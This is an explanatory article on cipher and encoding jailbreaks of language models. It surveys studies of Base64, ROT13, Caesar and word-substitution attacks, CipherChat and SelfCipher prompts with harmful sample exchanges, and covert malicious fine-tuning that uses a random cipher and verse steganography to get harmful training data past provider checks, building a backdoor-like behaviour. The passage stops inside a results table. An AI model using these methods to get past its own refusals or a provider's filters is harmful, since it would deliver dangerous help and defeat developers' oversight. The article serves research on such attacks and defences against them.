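# Cipher and encoding attacks on language models

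## Codes, language models and the ways models are kept safe

A cipher or encoding attack on a language model is an attempt to get harmful help by putting the request into a code. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests, mostly with examples in ordinary language. The same models learn Morse code and simple ciphers from their general training data, so a model may answer in code what it would refuse in plain English. An input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse is usually called a jailbreak. Researchers demonstrated the first coded jailbreaks with Morse code and Caesar ciphers in 2023, and in 2024 others taught models arbitrary codes inside the prompt. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies rewriting a request in another language, natural or artificial, as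 an attack that needs no access to a model's internals, so anyone who can type into the chat window can try it.

### Encodings and substitution ciphers

A message in ordinary language is the plaintext, and the same message in code is the ciphertext. An encoding is a public rule for rewriting text in other symbols. It has no secret key, so anyone who recognises the format can reverse it. Morse code writes "hello" as `.... . .-.. .-.. ---`. ASCII, a standard that assigns a number to every character on an English keyboard, writes it as 104 101 108 108 111. Base64, which programmers use to send files through systems built for text, writes each group of three bytes as four characters from a set of 64, so "hello" becomes `aGVsbG8=`.

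A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another symbol according to a fixed table. The Caesar cipher does this by shifting every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, h becomes k, and "hello world" becomes "khoor zruog". A shift of 26 gives back the plaintext, so there are 25 useful shifts, few enough to try by hand.

The table does not have to follow the alphabet's order. If any letter can stand for any other, there are 26 choices for a, 25 for b and so on down to one, which gives 26! (26 × 25 × … × 1), or about 4 × 10^26, possible tables. Each table is a bijection, a one-to-one mapping, so every coded symbol decodes to exactly one letter. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that a randomly chosen table almost certainly does not appear in a model's training data, whereas ROT13, which shifts each letter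 13 places, is common on the web.

Even a random table is weak cryptography because it replaces the letters but preserves how often they occur and where they repeat. E is the most common letter in English, so the most common symbol in a long ciphertext probably stands for E. Double letters also stay double, so the "ll" of "hello" becomes "oo" in the shifted version and a double letter under any other table. The scholar al-Kindi described this method of codebreaking, frequency analysis, around the year 850. A practised codebreaker typically needs about 50 letters of ciphertext, though Halawi and colleagues put the figure on the order of 100 characters.

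The same job is laborious for a language model, which has to count symbols, guess part of a table, test the guess on whole words and go back when the guess fails. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn unknown languages, using "new" languages made by scrambling the letters of existing ones. To make sure that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was not simply undoing the scramble, they gave it 150 passages of disguised Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish, with step-by-step instructions to guess the language, guess the method, decipher the text and translate it. The model failed at every stage. It kept guessing English for four of the five languages, and its deciphered text resembled the original barely more than chance would produce.

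An English plaintext, announced as English, would have been an easier puzzle, and Bafna and colleagues allow that a model with more data, better instructions or special training might manage. Newer evidence shows that models can break some old codes. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 64-number cryptogram, printed by Sir Thomas Urquhart in 1653, after 44 minutes of unaided work. The cipher used no letter table. Each number pointed to a word in the surrounding book, and the first letters of those words spelled out a prayer for Charles II. The result is therefore little evidence about random tables, but it rules out any general claim that models cannot break codes. Attackers who use unfamiliar tables usually have to teach them to the model first, because a model that must work out the table before it can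 read the request is in a much worse position than one with a puzzle, a stated goal and most of an hour.

### Tokens and unfamiliar text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from ordinary text, so a common word such as "hello" tends to be a single token, while a rare string such as "khoor" ("hello" with each letter shifted three places) tends to be split into several. A coded message therefore takes more tokens than its plaintext, and those tokens do not line up with the single letters the cipher operates on.

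*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) measured the lengthening with a GPT-4 tokenizer. It also encoded 501 harmless texts in nine ways and asked models from 2024 and 2025 to recover the originals. The table gives some of the results. Atbash reverses the alphabet, Bacon's cipher writes each letter as a group of five A's and B's, and the Vigenère cipher shifts letters by varying amounts set by a keyword.

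| Code | Tokens, relative to plaintext | Texts recovered exactly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Texts recovered exactly, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar, shift of three | 2.48 times | 98% | 66% |
| Atbash | 2.44 times | 92% | 12% |
| Morse | 6.90 times | 96% | 81% |
| Bacon | 7.93 times | 0% | 0% |
| Vigenère | 2.41 times | 1% | 1% |

Length alone does not explain these numbers. Morse code takes almost seven times as many tokens as plain text, and both models decoded it well, while GPT-4o mostly failed on Atbash, which is about as compact as Caesar. Maskey and colleagues conclude that the models can decode only the codes that were common in their training data. That is a little too strong for their own results, because the small reasoning model o4-mini, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, recovered 88% of the Atbash texts when the prompt included a worked example of each code.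 GPT-4o recovered 17% with the same examples.

Older models had already decoded shift ciphers better when they wrote out the steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 failed to decode anything for most of the 25 shifts when it had to answer at once. Its accuracy averaged 32% when the prompt had it work through the letters, and was close to perfect when the steps used numbers instead of letters. By April 2026, ordinary chat models could read a ROT13 message. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, sent several of them a harmless ROT13 sentence asking to be called Christopher. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all used the name in their replies, and DeepSeek's visible reasoning shows it converting the sentence one letter at a time.

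### Teaching a model a code

A user can teach a model a code in the prompt. The prompt might state the rule "shift each letter by three", show "hello" beside "khoor", and then give a new word to decode. Picking up a task from explanations and examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, and its effect lasts only as long as the conversation. In tests by Maskey and colleagues, examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's exact score on the Caesar cipher from 66% to 90%, but on Atbash only from 12% to 17%. The examples seem to have helped the model use a cipher it had already partly learned, and to have helped much less with one it had not.

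Researchers also use ciphers to test how much a model learns from the examples in its prompt and how much it recalls from training. In *ICL CIPHERS* (2025), Fang and colleagues use a fixed table to replace whole tokens in the examples with other tokens, so that a model cannot rely on having memorized the original text. Their "shuffle rate" is the share of the vocabulary that is replaced.

Bafna and colleagues' tests with invented, scrambled languages show that reading and writing such a language are different skills. Word lists, sample translations and notes on grammar made GPT-5.1 better at translating the languages into English, but helped little with translating from English. On measures of meaning, the translations from English were hardly better than word-by-word lookup. An automatic grader gave its worst possible mark to about 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those from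 English. The model never saw the letter table in these tests, so a prompt that includes the table sets an easier task. Even then, an attacker who wants the answer in code as well as the question is setting a harder task than one who encodes only the question.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The developer or a customer trains a finished model further on new examples, and the model keeps what it learns from one conversation to the next. Several companies sell this through a fine-tuning API. The customer uploads pairs of prompts and answers and gets access to the modified model, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Fine-tuning can use far more examples than fit into a prompt. It can also weaken the model's safety training. Yi and colleagues cite experiments in which a handful of harmful examples seriously weakened a model's refusals, and in which mostly harmless data weakened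 them too.

### Layers of protection

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of suitable answers, then commonly adjust it further with a reward model, a second model that scores answers according to human preferences. After release, Anthropic's staff may revise the reward models or change the standing instructions that a deployed model receives if the company's checks find a problem, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*.

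A filter is a separate classifier that checks the model's input or output and blocks text it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes prompt filters that can stop the model from answering, and that can be made more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar safeguards for a model with advanced hacking skills: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection of misuse outside the live conversation. Some of the classifiers are probes, which use the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) instead of the text. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past the trained refusals, which is a good reason to have additional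 safeguards.

Halawi and colleagues describe four further safeguards for companies that offer fine-tuning. A company can scan the uploaded data and reject harmful sets, mix in extra examples of safe behaviour, test the finished model on harmful requests before the customer can use it, and filter the model's conversations afterwards. All of these except mixing in safe examples depend on a person or classifier recognising harm.

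A coded request has to get past both the model's own refusal and the filter that checks the text. The refusal fails if the model understands the request well enough to answer but does not treat it as it would treat the plaintext. The filter is often a smaller and cheaper model than the one it guards, and if it cannot decode the message, it finds no harmful words. A request that gets past one of these obstacles may still be stopped by the other. A coded question may also get past the input filter but produce an answer in plain English, which the output filter can read.

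A filter can also block a code without decoding it. When Sweigart sent the message about Christopher to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a safety filter paused the chat, although the sentence was harmless. This was one message on one day, but the result fits Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, which warns that Base64 strings, hexadecimal sequences and the identifiers generated by version-control software can set off filters meant for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It advises users to explain in the surrounding text what such strings are for. Blocking everything that looks encoded would stop many attacks, but it would also produce a high false positive rate (the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged) among programmers, who routinely paste such strings.

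### Counting successes

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. The requests usually come from a public collection, so that different attacks can be compared on the same requests. Many papers use AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, or HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024. Each contains roughly five hundred harmful requests or tasks.

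The success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. In some early studies, researchers searched each answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and counted everything else as a success. In later studies, they more often had a second language model judge the answer alongside the request, and HarmBench includes a classifier trained for this purpose. People sometimes check a sample. If the answer is in code, the judge needs the decoded version. The rate also depends on the number of attempts, since an attacker who may try ten times per request and keep the best answer will report a higher rate than one who tries once.

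The phrase-searching method is especially unreliable for coded text, because a model that misreads a request seldom refuses it. The model answers a different question instead, and a judge that looks only for refusals records a success. Maskey and colleagues found an example of such misreading when they shifted the letters of harmless sentences by three places. One sentence was about how the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9 had revolutionised genetic engineering, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded its subject as "the construction of blue box9". This decoding scored 0.70 on a scale of letter-by-letter similarity where random guesses score about 0.19 and a perfect copy scores 1. Errors in the model's reply cause a similar problem. A bread recipe with a few wrong letters may still be legible, but the wrong quantity of flour makes it useless.

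Halawi and colleagues therefore require a successful attack to leave the model both unsafe and capable. They test safety with AdvBench and capability with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, comparing the model's accuracy in code with its accuracy in English. Low success rates also need careful interpretation, because the model may have recognised the request and refused it, or may not have understood the code. In the latter case, a more capable successor could be easier to attack.

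## 2023 to early 2024: familiar codes and hand-made ciphers

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted "another jailbreak" for it on Twitter, which was to talk to the model in Morse code. A similar trick with Base64 was already in circulation. The blogger thezvi listed the two together in *AI #4*, a newsletter from the same weeks, and added that any side task would work as a distraction. Researchers later tested a similar idea, that the effort of decoding matters more than the code, but the best-known explanation in 2023 was different. The scores below all come from 2023 and 2024 models that have since been replaced, so they don't show what works now.

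### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways. In the first, which they called competing objectives, an attacker can set a chat model's training to predict text and follow instructions against its training to refuse harmful requests. For instance, if the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement, the model tends to follow this harmless instruction. A refusal then becomes unlikely, because in ordinary text people rarely agree to something and then decline it in the next sentence.

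The second is mismatched generalisation, and coded requests are its clearest case. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model processes an enormous variety of text, including a good deal of Base64. It learns to read Base64 and, after some training in following instructions, can follow instructions written in it. Safety training uses much less data, with much less variety. It probably includes no harmful requests in Base64, so the model doesn't learn to refuse them and answers them as it would other instructions. Wei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ROT13, Barak's Morse code, Pig Latin, and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and symbols.

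Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their account only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety training data. They used the account to design attacks and checked whether the attacks worked. Later papers still refer to the account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis, but notes that why safeguards fail is still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from mismatched generalisation and tests whether attacks that a model withstands one at a time succeed in combination. Later researchers have also compared the account directly with its main rival.

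### What Base64 was worth

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 kinds of attack on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from a collection that Anthropic's testers had built. These requests were a hard test for the attacks because the companies had used such examples to guide their safety training. The researchers read every answer and labelled it a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the request, or unclear. The "unclear" label meant that answers that misread the request didn't count as successes.

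The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, depending on which part of the exchange was in Base64.

| Part in Base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Answer only | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |

Encoding the request had little effect unless the answer was encoded too. The first three rows differ by only one or two of the 32 requests, each of which counts for about three percentage points. In the last row, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 requests and Claude to 12.

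One of the transcripts suggests why. GPT-4 received a request in Base64, wrote out the decoded text in English and then refused it. Once the plaintext was in its reply, the model treated the request like any other. A model that has to answer in Base64 never writes that plaintext down. Wei and colleagues similarly conclude that what a model has already written in its answer influences whether it goes on to refuse. This qualifies the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, because GPT-4's safety training did apply to coded requests, provided that the model translated them first.

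GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety from Base64 was less reassuring, because 91% of its replies were unclear when both request and answer were encoded. In the example that Wei and colleagues print, it replied that it could not understand the message. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, where 62% of its answers were unclear and 16% were harmful. Claude's ROT13 answers were unclear 91% of the time. One ROT13 question about where to buy guns produced a list of websites that offer fonts.

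The labels also do not measure how useful the harmful answers were. Wei and colleagues thought that many looked informative and accurate, but they did not score accuracy. They also tried every attack on one harmless question, whose answer was "a unicorn". Claude v1.3 got it wrong when both request and answer were in Base64, the same setup in which it had given 12 harmful answers. One question is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that harmful answers are competent.

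Base64 was much more effective when combined with other techniques. Wei and colleagues combined it with the agreeable opening and a ban on the usual phrases of refusal, and success rose to 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude. Their most elaborate combination reached 94% and 81%, and then 93% and 87% on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. Without Base64, the opening alone had succeeded 22% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude, and the ban alone 25% and 16%. All the combinations included Base64, so the results don't show how well the other techniques would have worked together without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the combined prompts, and 97% of its replies to the most elaborate one were unclear.

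### The case for equally capable safeguards

Wei and colleagues argue that training larger models on more data can make mismatched generalisation worse, because it adds abilities that safety training may fail to cover. For example, GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but its safeguards were weaker in Base64 than in English. The researchers expected the pattern to continue and suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13.

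Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model cannot flag a Base64 message that it cannot decode. People who label training data also have difficulty with disguised text, and this will get worse if models learn to hide messages inside innocent-looking prose. Developers can't solve the problem by listing codes and training against each one, because models can find codes themselves. When they asked models to disguise a request so that an AI system could still reconstruct it, Claude v1.3 sometimes chose Base64 without any hint, and GPT-4 once combined leetspeak with a translation into Spanish.

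The argument is sound for a filter that has to understand a message before it can judge it. But the filter only has to read a request, which is often easier than answering it. A weaker filter can also block whatever it fails to read, though this produces more false positives. A filter about as capable as the model would avoid those extra false positives, but the developer would have to run a second model of similar capability.

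### CipherChat

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) focuses entirely on codes, which Wei and colleagues had treated as one kind of attack among many. Its method, CipherChat, begins the prompt by telling the model that it is an expert in the code and should converse in it without translating. The prompt then explains how the code works and gives three sample exchanges in code in which the assistant gives harmful answers. The coded request comes last, and an ordinary program decodes the model's reply.

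The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They took requests from a Chinese safety benchmark, 199 in each of 11 domains, and translated them into English. For English they used Morse, ASCII, Atbash and a Caesar cipher with a shift of three. For Chinese they used four character encoding standards. GPT-4 judged whether the decoded answers were unsafe, and in the crime domain it agreed with human annotators 96.3% of the time on average. People also checked whether 50 replies for each code were natural and relevant to the request.

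The table gives the results for the crime domain. "Sensible" is the share of the 50 human-checked replies that passed, and "unsafe" is the share of all 199 requests that drew an unsafe answer. The prompt for the plain-text row includes the harmful sample exchanges but no instruction about codes.

| Code | GPT-3.5 sensible | GPT-3.5 unsafe | GPT-4 sensible | GPT-4 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, plain text | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
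| English, Morse | 0% | not tested | 86% | 55.3% |
| English, Caesar | 0% | not tested | 94% | 73.4% |
| English, ASCII | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Chinese, UTF | 52% | 39.2% | 98% | 46.2% |
| Chinese, Unicode | 72% | 26.6% | 98% | 10.7% |

GPT-3.5 could not hold a conversation in Morse code or the Caesar cipher, but GPT-4 could, and it gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests. GPT-4's greater ability had made it less safe, at least in English, which explains the paper's title. The last row is an exception, because in Chinese Unicode GPT-3.5 gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as GPT-4.

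The share of sensible replies helps explain the difference. In ASCII, fewer than half of GPT-3.5's replies made sense, yet 37.2% of all its replies were unsafe. If the unsafe replies were among the sensible ones, about three quarters of GPT-3.5's sensible replies were unsafe, compared with roughly two thirds of GPT-4's. The same calculation gives roughly 75% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4 in UTF, and 37% and 11% in Unicode. These are estimates from samples of 50, and the automatic judge was right about only 79% of GPT-3.5's ASCII answers. They suggest that in codes both models could use, GPT-4's sensible replies were no more likely to be unsafe than GPT-3.5's, and that GPT-4 was less safe because it could use more codes and use them better.

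Results across all 11 domains were similar, with English ASCII averaging 72.1% on GPT-4 and 23.7% on GPT-3.5. In three domains (insults, unfairness and mental health), some codes produced unsafe answers nearly every time. However, "unsafe" is a broad category here. One question in the physical harm domain is whether using a mobile phone for a long time affects eyesight. No model needs to refuse that question, and an unsafe answer to it is a callous or misleading one. Since the sample exchanges showed the assistant behaving badly, some of the scores measure how readily GPT-4 copied a nasty tone. The crime domain is closer to what people usually mean by a jailbreak.

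At least one 2023 model could understand a code and still refuse harmful requests written in it. Yuan and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave sensible replies in ASCII 96% of the time and no unsafe ones. They do not explain why. Claude 2 may have had different safety training, or it may have recognised that the sample exchanges were harmful.

### SelfCipher, the cipher that encodes nothing

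The strangest result in the paper came from SelfCipher, a condition that uses no code. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert in "Cipher Code" and that the conversation will take place in it, without defining the term. The sample exchanges, the request and the answer are all in ordinary English or Chinese. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of the English crime requests, nearly as many as with the Caesar cipher, and to 53.3% of the Chinese ones.

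Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models have a "secret cipher" of their own and that the SelfCipher prompt brings it out. As further evidence, they report that GPT-4, when given this prompt, answered strings of jumbled letters, digits or punctuation with strings in the same style. Without it, the model declined to help. But the paper does not decode these strings or show that they carry any meaning, and a model that imitates the look of its input would behave the same way.

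The paper's ablations, which remove or replace one part of the prompt at a time, are more informative. The table shows GPT-4's unsafe answers in the English crime domain. A dash means the model hardly ever gave a sensible reply.

| Prompt | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Without the instruction | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
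| Without examples | – | – | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| With harmless examples | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

SelfCipher's effect almost disappears if either the instruction or the harmful examples are removed. When the researchers replaced "Cipher Code" with "English" and kept the rest of the prompt, the rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. The equivalent change in Chinese reduced it from 53.3% to 9.6%. So giving the model a role is not enough by itself, but the name does not have to refer to a code. GPT-4 also complied when the prompt used "fake language" or a made-up word, and refused when it used "human language", though the paper illustrates this comparison with a single request.

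A made-up word is hard to reconcile with a hidden code, since the model could not have learned a code by that name. A code would also have no obvious purpose when every word of the request and answer is legible English. Role play combined with harmful examples explains the numbers more simply. The prompt describes the conversation as something other than normal language, the examples show how the assistant behaves in it, and the model continues in the same way. Yuan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, proposing that an instruction to use a non-natural language may be enough to get round safety training conducted in natural language. But the model was still processing natural language, so SelfCipher looks more like a case of competing objectives than of mismatched generalisation.

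SelfCipher uses nearly the same prompt as the Caesar test, but without the cipher, and it scores almost as high, so the 73.4% with the complete prompt cannot be credited to the cipher. The second row gives a fairer comparison. With the instruction removed and only the harmful examples left, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to between 52.8% and 60.8% of coded requests and to 1.0% of plain ones. In the bottom row, where the examples were harmless, Morse and Caesar still produced many unsafe answers, so these two codes had an effect of their own. ASCII apparently needed the harmful examples as well.

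Yuan and colleagues also tried codes that could not have appeared in any model's training data, including a random table for the letters of the alphabet. These failed even with more than ten examples in the prompt, and the researchers concluded that a character-level cipher works only if it occurs in the pretraining data. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* later contradicted this conclusion with successful attacks that taught models random tables inside the prompt.

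### Swapping words instead of letters

Handa, Chirmule and colleagues (2024) at Arizona State University avoided the problem of unfamiliar ciphers by substituting words instead of letters. In *Jailbreaking Proprietary Large Language Models using Word Substitution Cipher*, they replaced some of the words in a request with unrelated words and gave the model a list of the swaps. "Bake a chocolate cake" might become "paint a purple tractor", with a note that paint means bake, purple means chocolate and tractor means cake. The code is new to the model, but it is very easy to undo and keeps the grammar of the sentence. It conceals very little, because the key is in the prompt.

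The researchers chose word substitution after asking GPT-4 to decode 30 harmless sentences in six codes. GPT-4 did best with word substitution and Base64, followed by ROT13. The researchers used word substitution on AdvBench, making two attempts per request and asking a follow-up question when an answer was incomplete. They judged all the answers by hand. The last row of the table adds a "priming" sentence, which nudges the model towards a full answer.

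| Request | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Random words replaced | 16% | 10% | 39% |
| Nouns and verbs replaced | 28% | 28% | 33% |
| Harmful words replaced, with priming | 50% | 34% | 59% |

The researchers had expected the choice of hidden words to matter. It did for the two OpenAI models, but Google's Gemini Pro was slightly more vulnerable when they chose the words at random. The last row combines the effects of the cipher and priming, and this first version of the study has no test of priming without the cipher.

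Handa and colleagues also put 42 harmless questions into the same code. ChatGPT failed on 23 of them, Gemini Pro on 13 and GPT-4 on 4. The researchers call these failures over-defensiveness, but they also counted replies in which the model misunderstood the question and discussed the substitute words themselves. Confusion may therefore partly explain ChatGPT's resistance to the attack.

### Measuring decoding against vulnerability

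In a later version of the study, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to relate a model's decoding skill to its vulnerability. They first built CipherBench, a decoding test with ten codes in three groups. The common codes included Base64 and ROT13. The uncommon ones included word reversal, which turns "laptop" into "potpal", and a keyboard cipher that moves each letter one key to the right. The codes they designed themselves included word substitution and a grid cipher that gives each letter a coordinate.

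The researchers encoded 20 harmless sentences and 20 strings made by replacing every character of those sentences with a random one. A model that simply applied the decoding rule should decode both about equally well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did about 23 percentage points worse on the random strings, so they were evidently relying partly on guesses about likely English text. Across both kinds of text, the two models decoded 45% of the items in common codes, 25% in uncommon ones and 16% in the new ones.

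For the attacks, Handa and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests, a priming sentence for each request, and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Each cell of the table gives the share of requests that the model decoded correctly, followed by the attack success rate.

| Code | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, priming only | – / 0% | – / 8% | – / 48% | – / 66% |
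| Base64 | 100% / 10% | 86% / 46% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 16% |
| ROT13 | 98% / 24% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 6% |
| Word reversal | 94% / 40% | 8% / 66% | 14% / 32% | 2% / 32% |
| Grid | 42% / 36% | 0% / 10% | 2% / 8% | 0% / 14% |
| Word substitution | 98% / 40% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 90% / 88% |

Word substitution was the most effective of these codes, or tied for most effective, on all four models. It obtained harmful answers to 88% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, but priming alone had already obtained them for 66%, as the first row shows. On the larger Llama, the cipher added six points to the result from priming alone. Its effect is much clearer on GPT-4o, which gave harmful answers to none of the primed requests in plain text and to 40% of those with substituted words.

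In the table, models that decode better are not consistently more vulnerable. GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request but answered only a tenth of them. Gemini gave harmful answers to 66% of the reversed requests, though it decoded only 8%. Handa and colleagues read some of the answers and concluded that a partly decoded sentence is often enough for a model to infer the rest. That is plausible for reversed words but less convincing for Llama 3.1 70B on ROT13, where the model decoded no requests correctly and the attack still succeeded 28% of the time. Each priming sentence was written to suit its request, so it may have given away the topic, and an automatic judge may have counted harmful-sounding answers to some other question as successes.

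The low scores for Base64 and ROT13 on GPT-4o fit the idea that developers had by then added familiar codes to their safety training. Handa and colleagues draw this conclusion by comparing the scores with figures from 2023, but the comparison is weak for Base64. The 34% that Wei and colleagues reported for GPT-4 was for a request and answer both in Base64, whereas the later study describes encoding only the request. The 2023 figure for encoding only the request is 9%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 10%. Better evidence comes from the later study's own table, where GPT-4o read Base64, ROT13 and word substitution about equally well but was much more likely to refuse requests in the first two. The forecast that a later model would learn to read ROT13 was also correct. GPT-4o decoded 98% of ROT13 requests, whereas GPT-4 had mostly failed to understand them.

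The researchers then layered one code on another by swapping the words of a request and encoding the resulting sentence, the list of swaps, or both. On GPT-4o, word substitution and word reversal each had a 40% success rate alone and 78% when combined. Word substitution followed by ROT13 reached 72%. GPT-4o decoded 92% and 80% of these requests, respectively, slightly fewer than with a single layer, so the success rate rose because the model refused less, not because it understood more. A doubly coded request is both further from anything in the safety training and harder to decode, so the result is consistent with either explanation of why codes succeed.

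Adding layers did not help against the other three models, which could rarely decode them. The best layered attack scored 32% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, half the rate for word substitution alone, and 46% on each of the Llamas. Layering also did not help against GPT-4o when the second layer was the keyboard cipher. GPT-4o decoded 14% of the encoded sentences, and the success rate was 42%, about the same as with no second layer. When both the sentence and the list were in the keyboard cipher, GPT-4o decoded none, and the rate fell to 8%.

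## June 2024: fine-tuning a model on coded text

Public codes such as Base64 are of limited use to an attacker because a filter built on a capable model can read them too. In June 2024, Halawi and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote *Jailbroken*, avoided this problem by teaching GPT-4 a code that no other model knew. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train it on harmless text in a randomly chosen substitution cipher, and their harmful training material appeared only in that cipher. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests in English but answered, in cipher, those written in the cipher. The researchers named the method covert malicious fine-tuning.

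### What the attacker and the provider can do

Attackers could already undo safety training through a fine-tuning service without using coded text. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a handful of training examples costing less than $0.20 was enough, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. But a company that reads the uploaded data or tests the finished model has a good chance of noticing. Halawi and colleagues consider these earlier attacks fairly easy to stop, and investigated whether an attacker could evade both checks.

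In their threat model, the attacker is a customer with ordinary access to a fine-tuning API, who chooses the training data and can then send the finished model any prompt. The provider can intervene at every stage, from the uploaded data to the finished model's conversations, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights loses that control once someone downloads them.

The provider also has to avoid rejecting legitimate data, which can look as odd as a cipher. Protein sequences, for example, are long strings of letters that mean nothing to most readers.

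### Checking the data

When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it said it passed customers' training data through its moderation service and a second system that used GPT-4. Microsoft has a similar check on its Azure cloud service, where a training job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity.

When Halawi and colleagues submitted their harmful data in plain text, OpenAI's check flagged 99% of it and rejected the job, but it accepted the coded version. This is the most direct evidence in the study because it comes from a test of OpenAI's own safeguard. For most of the later checks, the researchers acted as the provider themselves, using public test questions and GPT-4 as the judge.

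A provider could reject any data that does not look like English, which would probably stop the substitution cipher but would also turn away some honest customers. To show that this would not be enough, Halawi and colleagues repeated the attack using steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking material. Their code hides the message in verse. The last word of each line belongs to the message, and the rest is padding. A harmless example is "We light the stove before we bake / The kitchen fills with smell of bread / And no one goes to work today", which hides the words "bake bread today".

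The model has to learn the code from the uploaded data, so in principle a defender could too. Halawi and colleagues put 25 examples of each code in a prompt, and GPT-4 could decode neither. They expected that better prompts or more capable models might succeed. Ordinary software can break the substitution cipher by frequency analysis, so a language model may not be necessary for that one, and anyone who notices the verse code's pattern can read it easily. The provider's main difficulty is that it doesn't know which code to look for, and the attacker can choose another one.

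### Checking the training and the finished model

A provider can mix refusals into the training data to preserve the model's safe behaviour. It would presumably write them in ordinary language, as it doesn't know the code. Halawi and colleagues found that refusals in English did not prevent GPT-4 from learning to comply in code. The model learned both behaviours and switched between them depending on whether the request was in English or in code. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

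Refusals in English can even make the attack harder to detect. With them, the finished model gave no harmful answers to plain requests. In a comparison run without them, it gave harmful answers to 7.7% of plain requests, which might have led a provider to reject it.

After training, the provider can test the model before the customer may use it. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists 13 categories of harm, from harassment to advice on illegal acts, and says that OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many tests in any of them. Microsoft also tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers before deployment.

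Halawi and colleagues ran a similar test with the 520 requests in AdvBench. GPT-4 judged the answers using the three labels from *Jailbroken*. The table gives the results, including results for a version of the model that learned the cipher from harmless text but received no harmful training.

| Model and request | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4, English | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
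| Original GPT-4, cipher | 3.8% | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| Harmless training only, English | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless training only, cipher | 25.8% | 73.9% | 0.4% |
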